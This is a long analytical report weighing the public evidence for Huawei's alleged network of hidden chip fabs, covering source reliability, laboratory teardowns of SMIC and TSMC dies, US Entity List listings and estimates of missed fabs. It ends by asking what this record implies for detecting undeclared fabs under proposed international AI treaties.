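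By early December 2026, the public record supported only the older claims, that SwaySure is a Shenzhen-owned memory company and that it has a fab. Neither Huawei nor SwaySure had publicly confirmed a joint plant. Huawei may well be involved, given its other reported ties to SwaySure, but the July reports added almost no evidence that it is.

### How to weigh a source

The number of people who could have known about a claim independently of one another is a better measure of support than the number of articles. Reuters had two such people for the prototype, and another person separately confirmed the false identity cards. Many articles covered the memory fab, but their claims about Huawei's role traced back to one X account, whose owner gave no sign of having been inside SwaySure.

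It also matters how a source came to know something. Reuters described one person as familiar with a particular engineer's recruitment, which suggests how that person might know about the false name. The Elec's insider was partly repeating factory talk about who ran the plants. An engineer can be reliable about the machines nearby but know no more than a newspaper reader about who controls the company. This is especially likely at Huawei if its teams are as isolated as Reuters' sources described.

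Motives are harder to judge, because unnamed sources rarely explain theirs. People on a secret project may exaggerate its success out of pride, and people who want tighter export controls may do so to alarm Washington. Reuters' sources thought the project would miss the government's 2028 goal, which is slightly reassuring, since anyone exaggerating its success would have had little reason to say so. CanSemi was trying to sell shares, so it had an obvious motive to make its prospects sound good. But it was answering a stock exchange's questions, and the bank sponsoring its listing said it had checked customer agreements and interviewed the main customers.

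Exact numbers make a claim easier to test, though not more likely to be true. Investigators can check the figure of 140,000 wafers a month, for example, against the size of the finished buildings. The Reuters account was harder to test when it appeared, but if Chinese EUV machines are producing chips by 2030, a laboratory may be able to tell by examining the chips.

### The risks of talking

Reuters' sources asked for anonymity because the project was confidential, and they said it came under national security secrecy. Chinese law punishes passing state secrets to foreigners with up to life in prison, or death in the most serious cases. A single technical detail could identify a source if only a small team knew it, so journalists may have to leave out the details that would let readers check the story.

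Investigators can put people at risk even when they start from public documents. The environmental form for the Chongqing fab lists a contact person's name and telephone number. If a foreign researcher rang the equivalent person at a Huawei-linked fab, the call could draw police attention to that person, particularly since China broadened its anti-espionage law in 2023. Engineers who have left China can speak more freely, but many still have relatives there.

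## Taking apart the chips

A foreign laboratory can study a Chinese chip without putting anyone in China at risk. It buys the phone or server that contains the chip, takes the chip out and examines it under microscopes. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that does this for the chip industry, reached its first findings on Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone within about a day. Any other laboratory with the same phone can check the result, which isn't possible with most insider reports.

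### How a laboratory identifies a process

In a teardown, technicians first X-ray the chip's package, the casing that protects the silicon and connects it to the circuit board. They then open the package and photograph the die inside. The die's size, layout and markings often show whether the design is new. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process* records that the Mate 60 Pro's processor, the Kirin 9000S, has different markings and a different layout from Huawei's older Kirin 9000, although its name suggested a variant of that chip.

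Some markings include a date. In one version of a later Huawei phone, SemiAnalysis found CXMT memory packaged in week 45 of 2025, or early November. The date applies only to the memory, and the processor underneath could be older.

To identify the manufacturing process, technicians cut very thin slices through the die and photograph them with an electron microscope. They measure features that repeat across the chip, such as the distance from one transistor gate to the next (the gate pitch) and the height of a standard cell, a small block used to build circuits. They then compare the measurements with those of chips whose maker is known. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compares Huawei's Kirin 9030 with a cheap MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6 process. N+2 and N+3 are SMIC's names for the second and third generations of its 7 nm process. The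 N+2 figures below are partly calculated from the percentage changes the paper reports.

| Measurement | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | about 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Smallest wire pitch | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

Multiplying gate pitch by cell height gives a quick check on density. The product is 5 percent smaller for N+3 than for N6, which matches Ahmad and Wagner's calculation that N+3 has 5 percent more transistors per square millimetre. The smallest wire pitch is a worse guide to density. N+3's is tighter than the 36 nm pitch in Intel's newest laptop processors, but *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that SMIC's process is 38 percent less dense than Intel's.

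The measurements also suggest how SMIC made the chip. Wires 32.5 nm apart are too close together for a DUV machine to print directly. A manufacturer can instead print a coarser pattern, form a thin wall along both sides of every line and remove the original lines, leaving twice as many lines as it printed. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC did this twice, turning a 128 nm pattern into a 32 nm one for the transistors.

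However, such an inference does not identify a machine. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, Abt writes for TechInsights that the firm's analysis shows structures, materials and dimensions but cannot reveal which tools a fab used. Ahmad and Wagner did not try to identify which layers of the TSMC chip involved EUV. If the prototype in Shenzhen ever produces chips, a laboratory might notice that a pattern would have been very hard to make with DUV, but it would probably struggle to prove which machine printed it.

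Laboratories can also misread what they see. Ahmad and Wagner cut one slice that they thought went through the graphics processor and found an odd arrangement of transistors that looked like an unknown type of cell. A chemical analysis showed that they had cut into the memory next to the processor. They also warn that their finest measurements come from a handful of cuts and are approximate.

### Why a chip rarely points to a building

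A company that runs one process in two buildings wants identical chips from both, so a finished chip contains little evidence of which building made it. SMIC's linked buildings make the origin even harder to identify, because one wafer could pass through both. The manufacturer normally has records of which machines handled each wafer, but an outside laboratory does not.

It may become hard to tell even which company made a chip. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group at the government's direction. Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali was reportedly preparing a 7 nm line in Shanghai, and its chips could then have much the same dimensions as SMIC's. The same problem would arise if PXW used a process derived from SMIC's.

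None of the published teardowns discussed here attributes a chip to PXW, PXX, SwaySure or SiEn. These fabs may not have been making advanced chips for the products that the laboratories bought, or their chips may have looked like another manufacturer's. The teardowns therefore provide almost no evidence about the alleged network, although they provide plenty about what SMIC can do for Huawei.

### SMIC's 7 nm chips

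The first public sign that SMIC could make 7 nm chips came from a bitcoin-mining chip, the MinerVa. In July 2022 TechInsights reported that the chip appeared to come from a 7 nm SMIC process. The most advanced SMIC chips TechInsights had seen until then were 14 nm. SMIC had not advertised the process, and Manners (2022) reported in *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* that the chip had already been shipping for a year.

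Clarke, in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip*, wrote that people in the industry had fully expected the chip because they had long known that designs were being prepared for the process. The 7 nm label was also disputed. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, wrote that the spacing of some features was no tighter than in TSMC's 10 nm process, but that SMIC had used layout techniques TSMC introduced only at 7 nm or later. TechInsights settled on 7 nm because the standard cells were about the size of other companies' 7 nm cells.

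The title of one TechInsights follow-up, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, overstates the finding. Abt had said that the method could not identify the equipment, and SMIC used DUV machines from ASML. The text under the title claims only that SMIC lacked access to the most advanced equipment.

The bitcoin chip also did not show how useful the process was, because mining chips repeat a simple circuit many times, while a phone processor needs many kinds of circuit and a lot of memory. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* said only that the chip might lead to a "true 7nm process" that also included compact memory. Abt expected SMIC's production capability to be very limited.

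In 2023, Huawei put the Kirin 9000S processor in its Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights found features on the chip smaller than in SMIC's 14 nm process but larger than in a 5 nm one, and recognised details of the die as SMIC's. The die measured 107 square millimetres, 2 percent more than the older Kirin 9000. The measurements ruled out the possibility that Huawei was using old stock of the 5 nm processors TSMC had made for some of its earlier phones.

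Fist (2025), of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told a congressional committee that the phone had surprised US officials and revealed "a blind spot in our understanding of Chinese manufacturing capacity". The phone came out more than a year after the bitcoin chip, and SMIC was China's best-known chipmaker. Officials knew about the factory but had apparently underestimated what it could make and how soon it could supply a mass-market product.

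Such a surprise does not require much capacity. About 600 dies of 107 square millimetres fit on a 300 mm wafer. If half of them work and Huawei sells 10 million phones a year (both round numbers for illustration), SMIC needs to start only about 2,800 wafers a month. That is less than half the lowest estimate for the imaginary fab in the satellite example. A company could fit such a line into part of an existing plant, without putting up a new building that would reveal it.

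### TSMC's dies in Huawei's AI chips

The next major teardown, by contrast, found that a chip many people had credited to China was made in Taiwan. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported on 22 October that TechInsights had taken apart at least one of Huawei's AI accelerators and found a TSMC-made Ascend 910B. The findings were not yet public. *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (Bicheno, 2024) cites a Reuters report that TechInsights had told TSMC, which then informed the American authorities.

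The teardown alone could not show how Huawei had obtained the die. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* noted that TSMC might have made it before the American restrictions took effect in 2020. TSMC's orders suggested that Huawei had instead obtained it through another company. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024), the Chinese chip designer Sophgo had ordered chips identical to the one in the 910B, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but the match is strong evidence against that denial, since an independent designer is very unlikely to produce the same die by chance.

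TSMC may have been about as important a source of dies for Huawei as SMIC. Patel and colleagues wrote that October that Huawei had obtained thousands of advanced wafers through Sophgo and other design firms, a relatively low volume compared with the tens of thousands that SMIC had run for the 910B. Officials later gave CSIS a higher figure of two million or more dies, which would have taken at least 25,000 wafers at 80 dies each.

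The mistake matters even more for anyone estimating China's capacity from the number of AI chips Huawei sells. Suppose an analyst counted two million working dies and assumed that SMIC had made them all in a year. At 16 to 32 working dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed 62,500 to 125,000 wafers, or roughly 5,200 to 10,400 wafer starts a month. If SMIC's known lines could not have produced that many, the analyst might wrongly conclude that China had a hidden fab, when the chips had been made in Taiwan.

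### The latest Ascend and Kirin chips

The same problem affects the Ascend 910C, which combines two dies in one package. TechInsights completed its first analyses of the chip in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October that multiple samples contained TSMC dies, with older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Two million dies would be enough for a million 910Cs, more than the highest estimate of Huawei's 2025 output cited by the House committee. Some of the dies had presumably gone into 910Bs already. Still, large sales of the 910C would not by themselves show that China had built much new capacity.

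A few samples also can't show what share of all 910Cs use foreign dies. A laboratory tests whichever chips it can get, and they may come from the same early batch. To estimate the share, it would need chips from many buyers and several production dates.

SMIC still makes Huawei's phone processors, as far as the laboratories can tell. Before the Kirin 9030 appeared in the Mate 80 phones, observers disagreed over whether it would be a 5 nm chip, a 6 nm chip or an improved version of N+2, and SMIC had published no roadmap. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the new process as N+3 that December and found it well short of commercial 5 nm. Ahmad and Wagner reached a similar result in June 2026 at SemiAnalysis's new laboratory in Oregon. They judged the processor's performance equal to that of leading Android phones from three years earlier.

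The two firms' agreement is more reassuring because they are competitors, but competition also gives SemiAnalysis a reason to disparage TechInsights. Tom's Hardware noted that there was no official confirmation of SemiAnalysis's claim that TechInsights' owners were selling the firm and had underinvested in equipment. Both firms put some of their detailed results behind a paywall, so most readers have to trust their summaries.

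The Kirin 9030 teardown turned up another foreign part, Samsung memory in the Pro version. This type of memory has been in volume production only since 2022. Samsung says it stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, according to Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips*, a summary of press reports. If so, Huawei probably bought the memory through an intermediary, but the package does not show which one.

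Newer designs will take more work to interpret. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that in autumn 2026 the Chinese video channel Geekerwan took apart the Kirin 9050 Pro, the first Huawei chip to stack parts of the processor on top of each other. Stacking puts more transistors into the same area without a better manufacturing process, so density per package is no longer a good guide to what the fab can do. The layers could even come from different fabs, and a laboratory would have to examine each one.

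### Chips that never go on sale

A laboratory can start its analysis only once it has a product, and by then the fab has been running for at least several months. The bitcoin chip had been shipping for about a year by then. The delay is harder to measure for the 910B because nobody has published when TSMC made the die that TechInsights found.

Phones are the easiest products to get for a teardown because Huawei wants to sell them to millions of people. AI accelerators are harder to obtain because they go mostly to companies and data centres. If chips stay inside a military programme or a state laboratory, there may be no product to buy. A government that wanted to hide a fab could keep its chips in guarded data centres and destroy broken ones instead of reselling them. Investigators would then need a defector, a theft or an inspection to get a sample.

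### China's ban on dealing with TechInsights

China's Commerce Ministry made samples harder to get on 9 October 2025 by putting TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List, a register of foreign organisations it accuses of harming Chinese interests. The order bars the firm from trading with China or making new investments there. It also bans people and organisations in China from dealing with the firm, and in particular from sending it data or sensitive information. Earlier listings had mainly restricted trade and investment, according to *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025), an analysis by the Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC.

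The ministry gave one set of reasons for all 14 companies, many of them in defence. These included military cooperation with Taiwan, malicious remarks about China and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. The last reason fits TechInsights best. The listing came six days after the report on the 910C, so it looks like retaliation for the teardowns. But China announced sweeping controls on rare earths the same day, during a wider trade dispute with Washington, and may have been looking for companies to target in that dispute.

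China has apparently kept the ban in place. When it lifted or suspended measures against American companies that November, the changes covered listings from March and April, according to Akin Gump's *New Updates for 05-Nov-2025* (2025). Global Trade Alert's database entry *China* (2025) gives no revocation date for the October listings.

TechInsights kept studying phones after the ban. It published its Kirin 9030 findings two months later, and its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* has since reconstructed the chip's manufacturing steps. A phone can change hands several times before it reaches Canada. The ban does not apply to SemiAnalysis or Geekerwan.

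The ban may have a greater effect on AI chips, because a seller in China would be easier to trace. Huawei's main AI chip for 2026 is the Ascend 950, and there appears to be no public teardown of it yet. The ban may be one reason, though the chip is also new and one of its two versions was due only in the last quarter of the year. A sample would be valuable because Epoch AI describes the 950's memory as Huawei's own design. A laboratory could check whether the memory dies match those of Samsung, SK Hynix or CXMT. To link them to SwaySure, it would first need a chip known to come from SwaySure's fab.

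## What the investigations confirmed, got wrong and missed

No laboratory has publicly traced a chip to PXW, PXX, SwaySure or SiEn, so the evidence that these fabs work is far weaker than the evidence that they exist. The table compares the seven companies that The Elec counted as Huawei's. Where a date is marked "by", an earlier public report may exist.

| Company | Founded | Publicly known | First reported Huawei link | US Entity List | Evidence of production by early December 2026 |
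|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PXW | June 2021 | By mid-2022 | October 2022 | December 2022 | None public |
| SwaySure | March 2022 | By June 2022 | August 2023 | December 2024 | Public records reportedly show a working line |
| PXX | Unclear | By August 2023 | August 2023 | December 2024 | Had customers, according to CSIS's sources |
| SiEn | Before 2023 | Before 2023 | August 2023 | December 2024 | Had customers, according to CSIS's sources |
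| Fujian Jinhua | Before 2023 | Before 2023 | August 2023 | Before August 2023 | Small amounts of memory for AI chips |
| Pengjin | Unclear | By October 2024 | By October 2024 | Not in the December 2024 rule | None public |
| DGGMT | Unclear | By 2025 | By 2025 | Not in the December 2024 rule | None public |

The early claims about equipment have held up best. The Standard's *Huawei works way around ban*, which carried Bloomberg's October 2022 report, said that PXW had ordered machines, some from foreign suppliers, and expected delivery as early as the first half of 2023. Customer lists that toolmakers later gave Congress show PXW among the main Chinese buyers from ASML and Tokyo Electron. The lists also partly support the SIA's 2023 warning. They show that SwaySure, PXX and SiEn were large customers of all three American toolmakers, but they do not show whether the companies were buying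 for Huawei.

Bloomberg's sources also expected Huawei to buy most or all of PXW's output, but outsiders can't check that yet because PXW has no known output. Clarke reported in *Huawei, Shenzhen support creation of local foundry* that PXW planned to make 28 nm chips first, then 14 nm and 7 nm ones. No public evidence shows whether PXW started production in 2025 as planned.

The evidence of production is clearest for Fujian Jinhua. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in January that the company was making HBM2e, an older generation of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside AI processors. Its yields had improved, but it was producing only small quantities, mainly for verification and niche uses. The statement quoted on Slashdot about SwaySure's working line includes no volume or yield figures. There seems to be no reliable public figure for the current output of any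 of the seven companies.

### How long attribution took

The detection lag is the time from a company's founding to the first public report of a particular fact about it. Only PXW and SwaySure have founding dates precise enough to calculate the lag.

| Fact made public | SwaySure, months after registration | PXW, months after registration |
|---|---|---|
| The company exists | 3 | about 12 at most |
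| It has a reported link to Huawei | 17 | 16 |
| The US government has listed it | 33 | 18 |

SwaySure was easy to notice. In June 2022 EqualOcean reported the company's product, capital, state owner and best-known recruit, but its article did not mention Huawei. The press did not report that connection for another 14 months. PXW's link to Huawei took about as long to emerge, though it came from Bloomberg's reporting, while SwaySure's came from the trade group.

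The two cases differ mainly in how quickly Washington acted. It listed PXW two months after the first report of a Huawei link, before the company expected to receive its first machines, but took 16 months after the first such report to list SwaySure, which by then was a major customer of all five big toolmakers. PXW did not appear on the American toolmakers' lists of top customers, so the early listing probably limited what it could buy from them.

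These lags measure the time to an allegation, and Huawei's control of SwaySure was still unproven 57 months after the company registered. The starting date is also uncertain. If Huawei became involved only in 2023, the press may have noticed within months.

The result also depends on what counts as a link. A Chinese article mentioned the Huawei background of PXW's chief executive before Bloomberg's report did, and counting that article would shorten PXW's lag by a few months. Amir dates the first link between SwaySure and Huawei to the satellite images of 2025, and using that date would lengthen SwaySure's lag from 17 months to 38.

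A more serious problem is that the table can include only fabs that somebody found. It leaves out any fab that opened in 2022 and remains unnoticed, which would have a lag of at least four years. The press took only three months to notice SwaySure, a registered company that had hired a famous executive. A fab with neither a registered company nor a famous executive would probably take much longer to find.

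### What an Entity List entry confirms

The US government's reasons for the listings support a narrower claim than many press accounts make. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) does not name the company to which PXW might divert goods, although it names Huawei in the case of YMTC. The bureau either chose not to name Huawei in PXW's case or lacked the evidence to do so.

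That distinction soon disappeared from the coverage. DIGITIMES reported that the US government had listed both companies because they were part of Huawei's supply chain. It also described PXW as a buyer of equipment and materials, although the company's registered name is that of a chip manufacturer.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security did name Huawei in its reasons for listing SwaySure, PXX and SiEn. In the same rule it tightened the restrictions on PXW and Fujian Jinhua without mentioning Huawei in its reasons. The two rules therefore link three of the seven companies to Huawei by name, but not PXW, which the press had been linking to Huawei for longest.

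The bureau presumes that it will refuse any application to supply SiEn, but for PXX and SwaySure it considers applications for some less sensitive equipment case by case. The rule gives no reason for the difference, so it is hard to say whether officials had stronger evidence against SiEn or thought its products mattered more.

Pengjin and DGGMT are not among the 140 names the bureau added that day, but a company's absence from the list is weak evidence that officials had missed it. Reuters reported in July 2026 that an interagency committee had approved adding the memory maker CXMT in 2025, but that officials had held off. Apple had told the administration that it needed Chinese memory and wanted assurances that CXMT would stay off the list. Officials may also have known about SwaySure well before December 2024, so 33 months is the longest they could have taken to notice it.

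### Counting the independent confirmations

The number of reports about Huawei's fabs makes the claim seem better supported than it is. Suppose a reader thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each report of it is three times as likely to appear if it is true. Four independent reports would multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, making the claim about 99 percent likely. If three of the reports only repeat the fourth, the odds triple once and the claim is 75 percent likely.

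Most of the reports after August 2023 are closer to the second case, since they cite the SIA's warning, Bloomberg's coverage of it, or each other. It is harder to tell whether the Entity List additions also drew on these reports. In October 2024 the House committee, relying partly on Bloomberg, named SwaySure, PXX and SiEn in its letter to the Commerce Secretary, and the bureau listed all three less than seven weeks later. Amir then treated the listings as the strongest corroboration of the network. If officials had relied on the same press reports, the listings would have repeated the press's claim as if it were a separate government finding.

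The letter probably didn't cause the listings, because four or five government departments could hardly have prepared a case against 140 companies in seven weeks. But officials could have read the 2023 coverage, and the SIA could have briefed them directly. The rule doesn't include the evidence for each entry, so outsiders can't rule out that the coverage or a briefing influenced the listings.

Officials probably had their own sources on the toolmaker SiCarrier, because the bureau's entry for it includes an alias containing Huawei's name that the press had not reported. It is less clear that they had their own sources on the three fabs, whose entries contain addresses and alternative names but nothing as revealing about Huawei.

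The toolmakers' customer lists also pass, since nobody could have compiled them from press reports. But they may not be independent of the original warning, because at least one SIA member, ASML, was selling to these fabs. The Elec's work is partly independent because it drew on insiders and satellite images, but it came after the press had been writing about Huawei's secret fabs for almost two years.

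### Estimating how many firms both lists missed

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they haven't seen. They catch some fish in a pond, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. The method is called capture-recapture, and its formula is:

total = first list × second list ÷ overlap

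The capture-recapture method can estimate the total number of fabs from the overlap between the SIA's list of five and The Elec's list of 11. If all five are among the 11, the estimate is 5 × 11 ÷ 5 = 11, which suggests that The Elec missed none. If only four are, the estimate is 5 × 11 ÷ 4, or about 14, which suggests that about two fabs are on neither list.

The actual overlap can be checked only for companies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* reports that the two plants Huawei had acquired came from Fujian Jinhua and SiEn, that Huawei was helping PXW and Pensun (another name for PXX) build fabs, and that SwaySure was a future supplier. All five companies are on The Elec's list of seven, as Tsai and Li report it. The formula then gives a total of 5 × 7 ÷ 5 = 7 companies, again with none missing.

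That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the formula returns the length of the longer list whenever that list contains all of the shorter one. The lists are also very short. If nine such companies existed and both lists were random samples of them, The Elec's seven would include all five of the SIA's one time in six. With ten companies, it would happen one time in 12. Even on these ideal assumptions, two or three companies could therefore be missing from both lists.

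The real lists are far from random samples. The SIA's names had been public since 2023, so The Elec's sources could have repeated some of them. If The Elec had independently found only two of the SIA's five companies, along with DGGMT and Pengjin, its independent list would have four names, two of them shared with the SIA's, and the estimate would rise to 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 companies.

A fab founded in 2024 couldn't have been on the SIA's list, so the formula can at best estimate the number of fabs in 2025. Even that estimate is valid only if new fabs were as easy to find as old ones, which is doubtful.

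The estimate of 11 fabs is also flawed because it compares the SIA's count of plants with The Elec's count of fabs. The SIA appears to count SiEn as one plant in its warning, while Tsai and Li attribute five production fabs to it. A proper comparison would need both lists to identify individual buildings by address, and neither has been published in that form.

Both lists could also contain mistakes. If Jinhua is an independent memory company that sells to Huawei, removing it from both lists lowers the estimate from seven companies to six. The formula counts a company on both lists as real, even if the second list copied the first one's error.

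No adjustment can account for a fab that neither method could have found. Both lists depend heavily on what people in the industry know, so they are likely to miss the same things. They may both miss production at Huawei's research centres. Tsai and Li report that Huawei has ten research sites in Shenzhen, Dongguan and Qingdao, through eight affiliates, and that many analysts think they are large enough for limited manufacturing. The third phase of one Dongguan complex would cost about $4.3 billion. A count of fabs would leave out a production line inside one of these buildings, even though satellites could photograph the building and its owner would be known.

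### Mistakes about owners, progress and capability

Investigators can identify a building correctly and still name the wrong operator, as the dispute over whether a plant in Guanlan belongs to Huawei or SwaySure shows. Errors about a plant's progress are at least as common, because builders announce optimistic schedules and journalists repeat them.

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that a plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of the year and two more would follow in 2026. According to The Standard's *China aims to triple AI chip output reducing Nvidias dependency FT says*, the three plants' combined output could exceed that of SMIC's similar lines. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) notes that the plants' ownership was uncertain and that Huawei denied planning its own fabs.

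The output claim was ambitious. If "similar lines" means all of SMIC's 7 nm capacity, the three plants would need more than about 45,000 wafer starts a month. At the illustrative cost used earlier, $250 million per 1,000 monthly wafer starts, the equipment for that capacity would cost over $11 billion. The whole network bought an estimated $13 billion of foreign equipment in 2023 and 2024, and some of that was for making memory chips.

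Nearly a year after the first plant's deadline, no one has publicly confirmed that the plant has started. SMIC made the phone processor that Tom's Hardware covered in June 2026, but the new plants were supposed to make AI chips, and no one has published a teardown of the newest of those chips. The forecast looks too optimistic, but it may have been right about the first plant.

Patel and colleagues made a clearer mistake of this kind. In October 2024 they called PXW an advanced logic producer, although PXW planned to start with 28 nm chips the following year. They also wrote that SwaySure had a new kind of DRAM that would overcome the "memory wall", the delay while a processor waits for data. This DRAM does without the tiny capacitor that stores each bit in ordinary DRAM. They cited it as an example of Huawei developing much more advanced chips than Western companies. Two years later, reports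 about SwaySure describe a 28 nm line but no such product on sale. SwaySure may well have had a working design in a laboratory, but manufacturing it in a fab is much harder.

Some announced fabs never produce anything. China's best-known example is Wuhan Hongxin, or HSMC, which was founded in 2017, promised 14 nm and 7 nm chips, and closed in 2021 without going into production. By then it had a partly built site and a lithography machine from ASML, so investigators using satellite images and equipment records could have mistaken it for a future source of advanced chips.

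Before Sakamoto, the former president of Elpida, joined SwaySure, the Chinese technology group Tsinghua Unigroup had hired him to build a team of 100 in Japan for planned DRAM production in Chongqing. EqualOcean reported that American sanctions and recruitment problems hampered the effort. Counting Chongqing's planned output as part of China's memory capacity would have been premature at best.

None of the seven companies in the table is a confirmed failure. PXW's silence could mean that it has failed, or that it stopped publicising its progress after the United States listed it. Analysts who assume either that PXW is producing or that it has failed are going beyond the evidence.

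Other alarms remain unconfirmed, including the American suspicion that an ASML EUV machine had reached China and the 2026 reports of a joint Huawei and SwaySure memory plant. According to tbreak, the original leak about the memory plant said that the project had hired a former TSMC director as chief executive. With a name, investigators could look for the person in company records, although finding one would not prove that Huawei was a partner.

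### Memory chips without a known maker

Investigators have also underestimated what known factories could do, as the Mate 60 Pro showed in 2023. Huawei's memory may now be another case. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that Huawei was shipping its own high-bandwidth memory without naming a source, while no Chinese maker was yet producing it in volume.

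SemiAnalysis had predicted that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit Huawei's AI chip production, and Epoch AI now calls it the main bottleneck. Epoch estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its output of computing power could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Several known companies could be supplying some of the memory. CXMT has made HBM, though Reuters' sources put it two generations behind its rivals. Jinhua was making small amounts in January. SwaySure is an obvious candidate because of its reported ties to Huawei, but nobody has published evidence that it makes HBM.

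Huawei could also be using foreign memory dies under its own name. Its previous generation of AI chips contained memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

The number of memory stacks Huawei ships would help distinguish between these explanations. A few thousand could come from old stock or a pilot line. If Huawei ships far more than smugglers and the known Chinese makers could supply, investigators will have good reason to look for a fab missing from both lists.

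## What this record implies for finding a hidden fab under a treaty

The people who investigated Huawei's alleged fabs mostly wanted to know who ran them. Inspectors enforcing an international AI treaty would need to find undeclared fabs before they had made enough chips to matter. No such treaty exists, but several research groups have drafted or outlined one. Most of their plans rely on counting AI chips, since training the most capable systems takes thousands of them. A government could cheat by hiding chips it already had or by making new ones in an undeclared fab.

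### How many chips would matter

The answer depends on where a treaty sets its limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, four of which cap the computation used to train a single AI system. The caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty text with the strictest cap. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to halt progress towards AI that surpasses humans until developers can make it safe. Their draft would also require governments to declare any linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

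Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus implies that one Ascend 910C, which contains two dies, has about three quarters of an H100's computing power. At 16 to 32 working dies per wafer, one wafer yields the equivalent of roughly 6 to 12 H100s. The last column below assumes a small fab that starts 1,000 wafers a month, about a twentieth of PXW's planned capacity.

| Amount of computing power | In H100s | Wafers needed | Time at 1,000 wafers a month |
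|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for undeclared groups of chips in the MIRI draft | 16 | 2 to 3 | Less than a day |
| Enough to reach the draft's training cap in about a week | 1,600 | 140 to 270 | 4 to 8 days |
| A data centre that satellites can usually detect | 10,000 | 840 to 1,700 | 4 to 7 weeks |
| A very large data centre | 100,000 | 8,400 to 17,000 | 8 to 17 months |

A real fab would take longer, because the first wafers take months to process and fewer of the early chips work. It would also need high-bandwidth memory and a plant to package the dies. Still, even a very small fab could make enough chips for a serious violation of the MIRI draft within months of starting up. Under a cap of 10^27 operations, the fab would need 8 to 17 months to make 100,000 H100s, and the government would then have to run them for almost four months to reach the limit.

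That margin would shrink over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 100,000 H100s to train now would take about 11,000 in two years.

### What the proposals say about fabs

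Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes several ways to make chips in secret. A declared fab could make more chips than it reports, or contain unreported machines. A government could also build a fab without declaring it. Baker suggests finding undeclared fabs by using satellites and other national intelligence to look for construction, monitoring what suppliers sell, and inspecting suspect sites.

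The MIRI draft has similar measures. An international body would track every new AI chip from fabrication to its installation in a declared data centre, and production would stop at any plant where tracking wasn't feasible. The body would also monitor the plants that make memory and package the chips. A treaty council, initially just the United States and China, could cap the number of AI chips made each year.

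The researchers are fairly confident that these measures would work on fabs. Scher and Thiergart write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that treaty rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. They point to the small number of plants and to the EUV machines that the most advanced ones need. Koopmanschap and Barten go further, arguing that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because such a fab would be too large and complex to hide. They expect this to hold for some years, then weaken as violations require less computing power. Even then, they argue, a hidden fab would be easier to find than a hidden data centre large enough to matter.

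*Introducing Plan A* (2026), which summarises a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the most confident assessment. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips. The paper calls this step easy because only a few factories can make the chips, such as those of TSMC, Intel and SMIC, and the two governments could send auditors to all of them. The project expects 98.5 percent of existing chips to be traced and assumes that a cheating government has hidden the other 1.5 percent. It estimates that this government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the hidden chips.

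A hidden fab would undermine that estimate because it would keep adding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and 1.5 percent of that is about 300,000. If each chip counts as one H100, the small fab in the table would make about 300,000 more in two to four years.

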